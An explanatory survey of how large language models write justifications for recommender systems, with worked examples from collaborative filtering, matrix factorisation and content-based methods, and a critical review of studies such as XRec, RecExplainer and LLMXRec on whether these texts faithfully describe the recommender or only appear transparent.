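# Justifications written by language models for recommendations, and whether they make recommenders more transparent

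## What a recommendation justification is and what transparency means

A recommender selects and ranks items for a user, such as films on a streaming service or products in an online shop. Many services show a short text beside an item giving a reason for recommending it. This text is a justification, whether or not the recommender chose the item for that reason. For years, designers wrote justifications as fixed sentences with gaps for titles and names. Services can now use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent prose, to write a new justification for each user and item. The language model is usually separate from the recommender and may receive little information about how the recommender chose the item.

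Suppose a streaming service recommends *The Bourne Identity* to someone who has enjoyed James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films, and that its recommender found the film by comparing viewers' ratings, with no data on plots or genres. The service could tell the user that people who liked those films also liked this one, or that this is an action film about a spy, which the user tends to prefer. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives this pair of explanations as a hypothetical example. Both are true of the film, but only the first describes what the recommender did. The second is merely plausible, because the film does have spies in common with the user's history but the recommender never used that fact.

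Researchers often propose justifications as a way to make recommenders more transparent. But readers can't tell from the text alone whether it describes how the system chose an item or only gives reasons they might like it, and either kind of text may make them feel that they understand the system.

### The main kinds of recommender

Collaborative filtering uses patterns in many users' ratings or clicks and ignores what the items are about. In its simplest form, the system finds the people whose past ratings most resemble the user's, known as nearest neighbours, and suggests things they liked that the user has not yet tried. Another form, matrix factorisation, learns a list of numbers for every user and every item and recommends the items whose numbers best fit the user's. Each number is a position on a latent factor, a dimension that the model learns from the ratings and that comes without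 a description in words. Collaborative filtering needs no descriptions of the items and can suggest things that pleasantly surprise the user, but it has little data to work with when a user or an item is new.

A content-based recommender compares items with what the user has liked before, using properties such as genre, cast, director or the words of a description. For example, it might recommend a cover of a song the user bought. Its reasons are closer to ordinary language, since people already talk about films in terms of actors and genres. Its drawback is that it tends to keep recommending similar items.

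The label "knowledge-based" covers two different kinds of system. Some match requirements that the user states, such as a camera below a certain price or an investment with little risk, by applying rules to a catalogue or finding the items most similar to the request. This suits things people buy rarely, such as flats and cars, where past behaviour is a poor guide. Others search a knowledge graph, a store of recorded relations such as a film's genre or director. They follow a path from something the user liked to something new, for instance from a watched film to its genre and on to another film of that genre. The path is itself a reason for the recommendation, but Albert, Balfroid and colleagues (2024) note in *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* that people without technical training find such paths hard to understand.

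Many working systems combine these approaches. A language model can also both choose the items and justify them, but this does not guarantee that its justifications agree with its recommendations. Silva (2025) tested four language models in this double role and found that their explanations often failed criteria for faithfulness.

### Why templates came first

People wanted machines to explain their advice before recommenders existed. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace this wish to early medical expert systems, which often displayed the internal rules behind a diagnosis so that users could check whether it made sense. The builders of these systems also had other purposes in mind, such as debugging, education and persuasion.

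The usual starting point for recommenders is a 2000 study by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) report in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* that Herlocker and colleagues observed that many recommenders gave users no view of the process and no information beyond the recommendations themselves. Herlocker and colleagues also found that mentioning a favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive, though responses varied a good deal. Pure collaborative filtering makes no use of actors, so an explanation that mentions one could persuade people with a reason that played no part in the recommendation.

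Most early justifications were templates, fixed sentences with slots that the system fills from its data, such as Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought". Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) point out in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* that templates are simple, cheap and easy to control. A designer can check every sentence before any user sees it. But the sentences soon become repetitive, and they cannot adapt to the person or the occasion. Templates work worst with latent factors, because there is nothing readable to put in the slot. In Oshchepkov and Tommasel's template for matrix factorisation, users read that the model found latent taste factors in their history, which is true but gives them almost no useful information.

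A template can also be unfaithful. For their nearest-neighbour music recommender, the same researchers used a template that gave the user's frequent listening to an artist as the reason, then added that people with similar habits had enjoyed the track. Only the second half describes the method, because the recommender compared listening records and had no separate information about artists. The human who designed the template had given a reason the recommender did not use, which is what people now worry language models will do.

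A language model can draw on the user's history, facts about the item and a description of the recommender, if these are in its prompt, and on what it learned in training, such as what a film is like. It writes a few sentences from this material and has more freedom to choose their emphasis, their tone and the reason they give. For example, one of Oshchepkov and Tommasel's recommenders ranked items purely by popularity, regardless of the user. When the prompt included the user's favourite artists or genres, the language model could connect the popular item to those tastes, which made an impersonal recommendation look personal.

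### Seven goals, some of them at odds

Transparency is one of seven goals that, according to Tintarev and Masthoff, a designer may want a justification to serve. Many later studies have adopted their list. In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) turned each goal into a questionnaire statement about film recommendations.

| Goal | Definition from Tintarev and Masthoff | What users rate in the questionnaire by Balog and Radlinski |
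|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Whether the text helps them understand the basis of the recommendation |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong | Whether they could give feedback on how well it understood their tastes |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | Whether the text helps them trust the recommendation |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Whether it helps them judge how well they will like the film |
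| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Whether it makes them want to watch the film |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Whether it helps them decide sooner if they will like the film |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Whether it would make picking a recommendation easier |

Making a justification more persuasive can make it less effective. Tintarev and Masthoff measured effectiveness with a method from earlier work by Bilgic and Mooney. A user reads the justification and rates how much she expects to like the item, then tries the item and rates it again. The closer the two ratings are, the more effective the justification. If she expects a 6 out of 7 but gives the film a 3 after watching it, the text was persuasive but ineffective. The size of the gap matters here regardless of its direction, because otherwise texts that oversell would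 cancel out texts that undersell, and the average gap could be close to zero. In Tintarev and Masthoff's own four experiments, with films and cameras, tailoring the text to a user's favourite features made it less effective, contrary to their expectations, although it may have made users more satisfied.

Transparency is different from helping someone decide. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which may be just what someone needs to decide but reveals nothing about the recommender if collaborative filtering made the choice. The Amazon sentence reveals the method, but the buyer still has to work out whether the product is good.

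Users' ratings mostly do not show these conflicts. Balog and Radlinski had crowd workers recommend films to other participants and write the reasons, then asked the recipients to rate each text on all seven goals. The ratings for every pair of goals were at least moderately correlated. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while those for transparency and scrutability followed them somewhat less closely. Ratings on all the goals also differed sharply between films that appealed to the recipient and films that did not. A transparency rating therefore partly reflects the film's appeal, which matters when a study reports that users found one kind of text more transparent than another.

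### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

Some researchers, including Balog and Radlinski, reserve the word "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism behind a recommendation. They use "justification" for a plausible reason why the user might be interested, which may have no connection with the algorithm. Balog and Radlinski had the same worker choose the film and write the reason so that the texts would be explanations in this strict sense, though they had to trust that the workers reported their real reasons. Tintarev (2023) makes a milder distinction, noting that people sometimes use "justification" for a text that is useful but not fully transparent.

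Said (2025), in *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models*, classifies the output of language models as justifications. Said contrasts it with LIME and SHAP, two standard techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's result. A language model does not analyze the recommender in this way. It writes a readable case for the item from the user's point of view, so Said thinks it improves perceived transparency but not technical transparency.

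That conclusion rested on little evidence at the time. Said searched two years of publications, starting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and found that only six of 232 papers used a language model to explain recommendations. Said credits the point about perceived transparency to two of the six, and one of those, by Park and colleagues, had left user studies for future work. Park's system is also hard to classify as producing justifications. It ranked films without any opaque model, using preferences that users had expressed in conversation, and a language model then put those preferences and the films' features into words, so the resulting text could well be faithful. Whether a language model produces an explanation or a justification in the narrow sense seems to depend on what the designer feeds into it. Using "justification" broadly, for every such text, leaves that question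 open until someone has checked.

A justification is factually accurate if its statements about the item and the user are true, and faithful if its stated reasons are the ones the recommender used. Maes and colleagues call the combination "broad truthfulness", and they allow a faithful text to simplify if it omits only what is inessential. The spy-film text for *The Bourne Identity* is accurate but unfaithful. Their corrected version still describes the earlier films as action films with a spy hero, which is information that a collaborative filter does not use. This does no harm as long as the reader takes it as a description of the films and not as the reason for the recommendation.

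Their second example is meant to show the opposite fault. A content-based recommender suggests *The Bourne Identity* to someone who liked the Bond film *Casino Royale*, with the justification that it is also set in Paris. Much of *The Bourne Identity* does take place in Paris, but *Casino Royale* does not. Maes and colleagues class this as a factual error and offer a true alternative that mentions action, spies and well-known actors. Elsewhere, they say the mistake arises because language models tend to give too much weight to a user's latest message, so the model misidentifies what drove the recommendation. If so, the justification is unfaithful as well as false.

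Bad data would provide a clearer case of a text that is faithful but false. Participants in one of Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments complained that the genre labels, which came automatically from Amazon, were sometimes wrong. If a recommender had matched a film on a wrong label, a text reporting that match would have been faithful to the recommender but untrue of the film. Determining whether a text is faithful therefore requires access to the recommender and other tests, because checking the text against a film database only shows whether it is true of the film.

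### What the system does and what users perceive

Maes and colleagues also borrow Knijnenburg and Willemsen's distinction between objective and subjective aspects of a system. Faithfulness is objective because it concerns the relation between a text and a recommender, whether or not anyone reads the text. Perceived transparency is subjective and describes how much users say a justification shows them about how the system works. Researchers normally measure it with a questionnaire. Some studies also ask about perceived understanding, which is how well users say they know why they were shown an item. A person can feel sure why a film was recommended to her without knowing how the service ranks films in general.

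Results for the popularity recommender suggest that a justification can give the real reason for a recommendation and still score very low for transparency. Oshchepkov and Tommasel used a language model in place of human participants (an LLM judge) to rate the texts for transparency on a five-point scale. The recommender's template said that the item was popular, which was the real reason, and averaged 1.01 for music and 1.92 for films. Texts that a language model wrote with the user's profile in its prompt averaged between 3.40 and 3.71, even though the recommendations took no account of the user.

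GPT-4.1-mini produced these scores and had also written the texts in this comparison, so it may have scored its own style higher. It was given the user's profile, the item and the text. Much like users of a streaming service, it had no description of the recommender to compare the text against, so it could judge only how much reasoning the text appeared to contain.

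## Justifications for collaborative filtering

Users can learn from a language model's justification that a recommendation rests on other people's ratings only if a designer puts that information in the prompt or trains the model on it. Otherwise, the model will justify the recommendation by describing the item. The kind of collaborative filter determines how much of the real reason a designer can pass on.

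### What a neighbour method can report

Suppose three viewers have past ratings that resemble Anna's, with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and they gave a film 5, 4 and 5 stars. A nearest-neighbour recommender predicts Anna's rating by averaging theirs, with more weight on the closer neighbours: (0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5), or about 4.6. Each number in the calculation is either a rating or a similarity score, so a service could accurately explain the prediction by telling Anna that three viewers with similar tastes gave the film 5, 4 and 5 stars. Some neighbour methods compare items instead of people. They treat two films as similar if the same viewers liked both, so the explanation is that people who liked one film also liked the other.

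A designer can give such facts to a language model as evidence. The system in *Bridging Collaborative Filtering and Large Language Models with Dynamic Alignment, Multimodal Fusion* (2025) supplies an item's closest neighbours and attributes drawn from text and images. In the paper's example, the evidence for recommending *The Martian* is that the top neighbours watched *Interstellar* and *Gravity* and that the film shares science-fiction attributes. The generated text says that the user's recent science-fiction viewing resembles that of people who watched *The Martian*, which is a collaborative reason. It also says that the film's "space survival" attributes match the user's preferences, although the listed evidence doesn't mention them. This addition might be faithful, since the recommender does use content, but it might equally come from information about the film in the language model's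 training data.

The same design has a training penalty meant to make the text depend on the evidence. It is described as penalising cases where removing the evidence does not reduce accuracy, but the formula as printed instead penalises cases where the evidence improves accuracy by more than a set margin.

### Why latent factors are hard to put into words

Matrix factorisation computes scores from latent factors instead of neighbours, so it has no neighbours to report. Suppose a model with two latent factors gives a user the numbers 1.2 and −0.8 and a film the numbers 0.9 and −1.1. It multiplies the numbers factor by factor and adds the results to get 1.08 + 0.88 = 1.96. The second factor raises the score because both numbers are negative, but nothing in the model indicates what that factor represents.

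An analyst could look at the films with the highest and lowest numbers on a factor and give it a name such as "seriousness". But the factors are partly arbitrary. Doubling every user's number on a factor and halving every film's would leave all the predictions unchanged. So would blending two factors into two new ones and adjusting the films' numbers to compensate. Many different sets of factors therefore produce identical recommendations, and an analyst might give the factors in each set different names.

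### A factorisation built from user types

One way around this is to restrict the factors so that they mean something from the start. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, do this with a model usually shortened to BSSMF. It starts from a table of ratings X, with a row for each film and a column for each user, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

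X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a "user type", an imaginary viewer with a rating for every film. These ratings must lie on the same scale as the real ones, for instance from 1 to 5. Each column of H holds a real user's weights on the types, which cannot be negative and must sum to one. A predicted rating is therefore a weighted average of the types' ratings and always falls within the scale.

Take a user whose weights on three types are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table works out the predictions for two hypothetical films.

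| User type | User's weight | Type's rating of film A | Contribution | Type's rating of film B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 3.22 | 4.0 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Predicted rating | | | **4.07** | | **4.16** |

A faithful justification for film A could tell the user that her ratings mostly resemble those of a type of viewer who would give it 4.6. A justification for film B would need to say that it ranks slightly higher because the two smaller types like it so much more than film A, even though her main type prefers film A. The largest contribution to a film's score therefore does not always explain why it ranks above another.

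Vu Thanh and colleagues contrast their types with an earlier model that limited the predictions but not W. The columns of W could therefore contain impossible ratings, so they could only be "eigen users", mathematical building blocks that don't resemble any viewer. Vu Thanh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, only one pair of tables fits the data, apart from trivial differences. That would make the types much less arbitrary than ordinary latent factors. However, the proof does not cover data with missing ratings, which is what recommenders normally have.

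### Turning user types into sentences

*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) used this model to recommend films and a language model to write the justifications. The data covered 100 films and 135,616 users. Most of the users came from the public MovieLens dataset, and 440 were participants who had each rated ten films. About 71 per cent of the possible ratings were missing, so another set of types might have fitted nearly as well. The researchers tried three, five and ten types. Three gave the smallest error on ratings held back for testing, but the researchers chose five to balance accuracy with a useful number of distinct types.

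Their first prompt asks the language model to describe the types. For each one, the model receives all 100 films, ordered by the type's predicted rating, with their titles, scores and genres. It has to write at most 100 words, avoid long lists of films, and never claim that a type likes a film it rates below 4. The descriptions must also differ clearly from one another. The results include an "Epic Enthusiast" who favours films like *Saving Private Ryan* and *Braveheart*, a "Thought Provoker" drawn to dark, psychological themes, and a "Dark Explorer" who likes intense and unconventional stories.

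The factorisation used only ratings, and a type is just a list of 100 predicted scores. At this step, the language model uses the films' titles and genres to infer a taste that could explain those scores. This taste may be a reasonable summary, but the ratings could have other causes, such as a film's age or fame. The model might also exaggerate small differences between types because their descriptions have to be distinct. For example, it's not obvious how the Thought Provoker's taste for *Fight Club* differs from the Dark Explorer's taste for *Joker*.

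Manderlier and colleagues use the second prompt to generate a justification for a particular film. In the version they call model-based, they tell the language model how X, W and H fit together and that a film's score is a weighted average over user types. They then instruct it to explain the film's appeal "without mentioning matrix factorization or user type weightings", and to bring out broad trends rather than link the film to a single type. The justification can be at most two sentences long and should emphasise themes, tone, style or emotion and make the user curious.

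The user therefore never learns how the recommendation was made. According to one sample text, the reader will love *Jurassic Park* for its mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition, with stunning visuals. Like the spy-film text for *The Bourne Identity*, it reads as if it came from a content-based recommender. Manderlier and colleagues regard this strategy as the faithful one, and the information in the prompt does come from the model. But the instructions keep the reason for the recommendation, which was the weights and the other viewers, out of the text. A designer could instead have asked for a sentence about viewers with similar ratings.

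The sentence would also have to leave out the role of chance. To vary the recommendations, the system drew three films at random for each person from a pool of up to 20 with a predicted rating of at least 4, instead of showing the three with the highest predicted ratings. A film's chance of being drawn was proportional to its score, but since all the scores lay between 4 and 5, the highest-rated film in the pool was at most 25 per cent more likely to be drawn than the lowest-rated. Drawing at random raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95. The weighted average explains why a film was in the pool, but chance largely determined which films were drawn from it, and none of the prompts mentions this.

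For comparison, the researchers wrote a history-based prompt. It contains the film's title and genres and those of films the user had rated at least 4, with no information about the factorisation. A typical result recommends *The Martian* because it combines space adventure with a moving story, like *Interstellar*. A third prompt combines both kinds of information and keeps the ban on mentioning the mechanism. (Participants later rated the history-based texts as slightly more transparent than the model-based ones.)

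Manderlier and colleagues consider the history-based texts unfaithful because the model does not directly use liked films to recommend new ones. They are right about the reasons given in the texts, since the model contains no information about space adventures. But the user's past ratings determine her weights. A high rating for *Interstellar* can move her closer to types who rate it highly, and those types may also rate *The Martian* highly. A history-based text could be faithful if it described that link.

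### Adding a writer after the recommender

Most services don't run a recommender with readable user types, so researchers have also tried adding language models to existing systems. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage design called LLMXRec. An ordinary recommender chooses an item, and a separate language model then writes the justification from the user's history, a user profile and the item's category.

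Luo and colleagues fine-tune only a small part of the language model. This can make the justifications more fluent and easier to control, but it doesn't give the model access to the recommender's workings. The recommender contributes only its choice of item, although they describe the arrangement as a close collaboration between the two systems.

The language model can therefore replace the collaborative reason with one about the item's content as soon as it starts to write. If a nearest-neighbour method and a popularity ranking chose the same film for the same person, the model would receive the same prompt both times, so it could give a different reason for each only by luck. The advantage is that a service can add the model to almost any recommender without changing the recommender.

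### Training a language model to imitate the recommender

*RecExplainer* (Lei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to make the same predictions as the recommender. The language model then serves as a surrogate, which people can question in place of a system they can't read. Earlier surrogates were often decision trees or simple linear models, which people can inspect but which are usually too simple to copy a complex recommender well.

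The recommender was SASRec, which predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of their past choices. Lei and colleagues trained SASRec, then left it unchanged while they fine-tuned a language model, Vicuna, on exercises whose correct answers came from SASRec rather than from users' actual next choices. Vicuna had to name the item SASRec would recommend, rank five items as SASRec would, and decide whether SASRec would predict that the user would like an item. Further exercises taught it about the items, and general conversations helped it keep its ordinary language skills.

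No exercise included a correct explanation of a SASRec recommendation, because none was available. Lei and colleagues reason that a language model able to predict the recommender's choices may have learned its logic and can then describe it. This inference is the method's weak point, because two systems can reach the same answer in different ways. SASRec finds patterns in which items tend to follow one another, but a language model given the items' titles could often make the same prediction just from the fact that someone buys PlayStation games.

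Lei and colleagues built three versions, which differ in how they represent users and items. One reads the titles in the user's history. Another reads SASRec's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each user and item, after a small trained network converts them into a form the language model can use. The hybrid version reads both.

The embeddings-only version was the best at predicting whether SASRec would expect a user to like a video game, but its explanations were the worst. A model that imitates a recommender's predictions well therefore does not necessarily explain them well. The embeddings-only version agreed with SASRec 94 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the hybrid, 84 per cent for the titles-only version and 50 per cent for Vicuna without this training. GPT-4, as the judge, gave its explanations an average of 1.67 out of 3, against 2.52 for the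 hybrid and 2.07 for the untrained Vicuna. The embeddings-only version made up purchases because the embeddings do not preserve enough detail. When asked to list a user's past video games, it recovered only about 12 per cent of them.

Even the hybrid's high marks do not show that its explanations described how SASRec reached its results, because a plausible reason that SASRec had never used could also get full marks. GPT-4 and three human raters saw the user's history, the item, and whether SASRec favoured it. They judged whether the language model had predicted SASRec's result correctly and whether its explanation fitted the history and the item.

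The researchers also trained a model to predict SASRec's score for an item from the explanation alone. For video games, its mean squared error was 1.28 with the hybrid's explanations and 3.48 with ChatGPT's, so the hybrid's explanations clearly carry information about how highly SASRec scores an item. But an explanation could convey this just by stating confidently that the user will like the game, regardless of the reasons it gives.

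In one demonstration by Lei and colleagues, SASRec recommended *Tales of Symphonia Chronicles*, a PlayStation 3 role-playing game, to someone who owned several other PlayStation 3 games. They asked the hybrid to explain the recommendation by platform and then by genre. It gave the PlayStation 3 as a reason only when asked about platforms. When asked about genres, it discussed role-playing, combat and themes, and compared the game's party system and combat to *Burnout Paradise*, a racing game. SASRec had made the recommendation by a single calculation, so the reason for it cannot have changed with the question. Lei and colleagues nevertheless present the different explanations as a strength, because users can ask for the kind they want.

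### Feeding embeddings in through an adapter

*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) also gives a language model embeddings, but doesn't train it to imitate a recommender. The embeddings come from LightGCN, a collaborative filter that treats users and items as points in a network and links each user to the items she has bought or visited. Each point starts with its own list of numbers. In every round, LightGCN recalculates a user's list from the lists of her linked items, and an item's list from those of its linked users. After a few rounds, a user's numbers also reflect what people with similar purchases have bought. LightGCN averages each point's lists from all rounds, then scores an item by multiplying the user's numbers by the item's and adding the results, as in matrix factorisation.

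An adapter then converts each of these lists of 64 numbers into a form that the language model can use. It combines eight simple conversions, and a gate sets how much of each to use. The results go into reserved places in the prompt and again into every layer of the language model, because Ma and colleagues expected a single position to lose influence in a long prompt. The prompt also contains the item's name and short profiles of the user and the item, which another language model wrote from item descriptions and reviews. Only the adapter changes during this training.

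The adapter learns to produce texts like its training examples, so its output depends heavily on where those examples come from. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each user's own review of an item as a sentence about why the user would enjoy it. One reviewer described a date night with slow service at first, good drinks and amazing food. GPT-3.5 wrote that the user would enjoy the business for its delicious food, great drinks and cozy atmosphere.

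The rewritten review gives a customer's reason for liking a restaurant after eating there. LightGCN never used the review and only had a link between the customer and the restaurant. XRec's training therefore teaches it to predict what a customer would praise, and it rewards reasons based on the item's content even though the embeddings are purely collaborative. The headline scores also measure how closely a text matches the rewritten review. For Amazon books, Ma and colleagues reported 82.6 out of 100 on the main measure, compared with 78.8 for the best earlier system.

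Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec*," repeated the XRec study with a different scoring model, Llama 3.1, which generally gave lower scores. They confirmed that XRec writes a different text for each pair of user and item, and that inserting the embeddings at every layer helps. In their tests, XRec did not consistently beat the older systems, and the written profiles did not always improve the texts. They also ran experiments on Amazon books that give some idea of what the embeddings contribute.

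| Version of XRec | Average match with the rewritten review (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 67.1 |
| Without the written profiles | 64.9 |
| Embeddings in the prompt but not in every layer | 60.4 |
| Without embeddings | 57.8 |
| Same random embeddings for every user and item | 57.3 |

The last two versions scored about ten points below the complete system, which suggests that the embeddings carry useful information about particular users and items. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the version with random embeddings sometimes produced broken sentences full of numbers, and Mishra and colleagues tested it on only a tenth of the data. Texts generated with embeddings also tended to start with "The user would enjoy", while without them the language model often just described the restaurant or book.

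XRec could write a convincing reason even with random embeddings. For example, it wrote that a user would buy one book for its blend of science fiction and paranormal elements, its captivating plot and its love story. The embeddings were identical for everyone, so these details must have come from the rest of the prompt or from the language model. A reader could not tell from the text that the collaborative information was missing.

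Mishra and colleagues consider XRec's independence from the recommender its biggest limitation. A service can use XRec to justify the choices of any recommender, but the embeddings still come from LightGCN and may not reflect how that recommender works. They expect this to be the biggest problem when a recommender makes an unusual choice, which is also when users would most want to know why. They add that XRec does not guarantee faithful explanations, and that the rewritten reviews do not necessarily reflect the reasons for a recommendation.

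A more recent design first turns the collaborative information into text. In *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation*, Anwaar, Khan and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to write out reasoning about collaborative patterns, then use that reasoning to train a single model that both recommends and explains. They filter out poor reasoning by scoring it for coherence, completeness, relevance and consistency. The text makes the patterns easier for people to inspect, but an invented reason could also be coherent, complete and relevant.

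## Justifications from item features and reviews

A content-based recommender chooses items by their named properties, so a faithful justification only has to report which properties matched. Language models often add reasons beyond these matches. Many systems also learn to write justifications from customer reviews, which describe what people thought of an item rather than why a recommender chose it.

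### From a profile to a sentence

The recommender first builds a profile of every film and every user. *Recommendation Algorithms* (2026) describes film profiles that list genre, year, cast and director, and user profiles that record preferences for actors, directors and genres. A simple version uses genres alone. Suppose a user has liked ten films, some of which have several genres. Eight are dramas, five are romances, four are war films, two are Westerns and one is a comedy. Her profile is the share of her liked films in each genre. A film's profile has a 1 for each of its genres and a 0 for the rest.

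| Genre | User's profile | *Legends of the Fall* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Romance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| War | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Western | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Comedy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | **1.9** |

Cosine similarity, a common measure of how well two profiles match, divides this sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The user's list has a length of about 1.049 and the film's has a length of 2, so the score is 1.9 ÷ (1.049 × 2), or about 0.91. A romantic comedy would score 0.40, so the recommender ranks *Legends of the Fall* above it.

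The system then picks the matching genres and puts them in a prompt with the film's title and an instruction to write a short reason. A faithful result would be "We recommend *Legends of the Fall* because you mostly like dramas, and often romances and war films."

That sentence is right to leave out Westerns. The Western label adds 0.2 to the sum, but it also makes the film's list longer, and without it the film would score 0.94. The label therefore slightly lowered the film's score, even though the user has liked two Westerns, so a text that gave it as a reason would be unfaithful. A designer could avoid this by recalculating the score without each genre in turn and passing on only the genres whose removal lowers it.

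### What the language model adds

In a 2024 study summarised in Sasai's *LLM-generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2025), Lubos and colleagues tested a feature-based pipeline. A simple algorithm chose the films, and the language model Llama 2 had no part in the choice. Llama 2 wrote its own explanations from the same input that a template used.

For *Legends of the Fall*, the template listed romance, drama, war and Westerns as genres the user likes, and added that the film resembles others she has liked. The language model also started with genres, listing drama, romance and war, then described an epic about two brothers and their families, with themes of love, loss and loyalty during the First World War. It ended by praising the sweeping landscapes and emotional depth, and calling the film "sure to captivate" the user.

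Only the opening describes the match. A recommender that compares genres has no information about landscapes or loyalty, and Sasai suggests that such additions may come from the language model's background knowledge. The number of brothers is also wrong, since Netflix's *Legends of the Fall* page describes the three sons of a Montana rancher. Correcting it would still leave the landscapes as an apparent reason for the recommendation. *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* reports that participants in the study liked the extra background, so designers may be reluctant to remove it.

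Prompts often encourage such additions. The prompt in *Shielded RecRL* (2026) gives the language model a user's reading history and favourite genres, and a book's description and genres. It tells the model to highlight the book's appealing aspects and explain why the user would enjoy it, in 30 to 45 words. It doesn't include the book's ranking score or the features that raised that score, so the model has to choose the reasons itself.

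The instructions also affect how much the text reads like an advertisement. Oshchepkov and Tommasel gave a language model the same information twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to write as a critic for a personalised newsletter. Their LLM judge rated the texts written as a critic about 0.3 points more persuasive on a five-point scale, but slightly less transparent.

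### Training on reviews

Researchers can train a model specifically to write justifications instead of prompting a general-purpose one. This requires many examples of good justifications, and shopping and travel sites have millions of reviews in which people explain what they liked. *Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) traces this approach from Att2Seq and NRT, which used an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. PETER followed in 2021 and, according to *Beyond a Single Story* (2026), was the first such generator to use a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its successor, PEPLER, used GPT-2, a model already trained on large amounts of text.

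Each training example consists of a user, an item and the user's review of the item. The generator represents the user and the item as lists of numbers and learns to predict the review word by word. Given a new user and item, it writes the kind of review it predicts the user would write. As in XRec's training, a hotel guest's praise for the pool trains the generator to mention the pool.

In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object that treating reviews as explanations confuses a user's opinion with the system's reasoning. In their sample outputs, PETER wrote "i would recommend this hotel for a short stay", and one version of PEPLER wrote only "good value". For a business on the review site Yelp, another version of PEPLER wrote that it was not sure it would be back and probably would not, which is believable in a review but strange beside a recommendation. The paper also proposes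 a method for basing the text on the features that most influence the recommender.

Some generators also predict the user's rating, and a few are trained to match the text's tone to that rating. This would prevent negative text from appearing beside a high predicted rating. But a positive sentence about a hotel's pool could still accompany a high predicted rating that the pool did not affect.

Later systems use reviews more selectively. ExBERT picks out the most relevant of a user's past reviews before it writes a justification, while G-Refer, like XRec, learns from rewritten reviews. Reviews still determine what counts as a good reason, and researchers still score such systems by comparing their wording with a reference text, as Anwaar and colleagues did in 2026.

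### Do the texts agree with the reviews?

A generator that only imitates reviews can still be tested on whether it gets the user's opinions right. Kabongo and Guigue (2025) built a benchmark for this in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, using about 1.1 million Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports goods and mobile phones.

They first used the language model Llama 3 8B to break each review into short statements, each giving one opinion about one aspect of the product. The model assigned every statement one of ten topics for that product category and marked it as positive, negative or neutral. In their example, a review of a sweater bought as a gift for the writer's sister yields three statements: the design is really cute, the material feels cheap, and the sweater runs true to size. The statements leave out the sister and the writer's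 long history with the brand. Fixed rules then join the statements into a reference text, which says that the user would appreciate the design, may dislike the material and seems indifferent to the fit.

To test a generator, Kabongo and Guigue split its text into statements too. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scores how well the reference supports each statement, and the average score is the text's precision. Recall is the extent to which the generated text covers the statements in the reference. Suppose a generator wrote that the sweater has a cute design and soft material. The reference supports one of these two statements, so precision is 50 per cent. The text covers one of the three reference statements, so recall is 33 per cent.

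They trained and tested six generators. The table gives each one's lowest and highest average across the five product categories.

| Generator | Type | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | Older neural network | 4.4–21.0 | 0.3–10.4 |
| Att2Seq | Older neural network | 23.3–28.2 | 18.9–23.9 |
| PETER | Transformer trained from scratch | 18.5–24.4 | 12.0–15.0 |
| CER | PETER with text matched to the rating | 19.1–26.0 | 11.8–16.8 |
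| PEPLER | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 15.7–25.6 | 12.5–20.8 |
| XRec | Llama 2 with collaborative embeddings | 23.0–32.9 | 19.1–29.9 |

Precision ranged from 4.38 per cent for NRT on toys to 32.88 per cent for XRec on sports goods. Att2Seq had higher precision than the newer PETER and PEPLER in every category.

The same texts scored high on BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, at between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. "The material feels soft" and "the material feels cheap" give the buyer opposite information, but they can still score as very similar because they differ only in the last word, and both last words describe fabric. The references also repeat the same stock phrases about what the user would appreciate or dislike,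 so a generator can probably get a good part of its score by learning those phrases.

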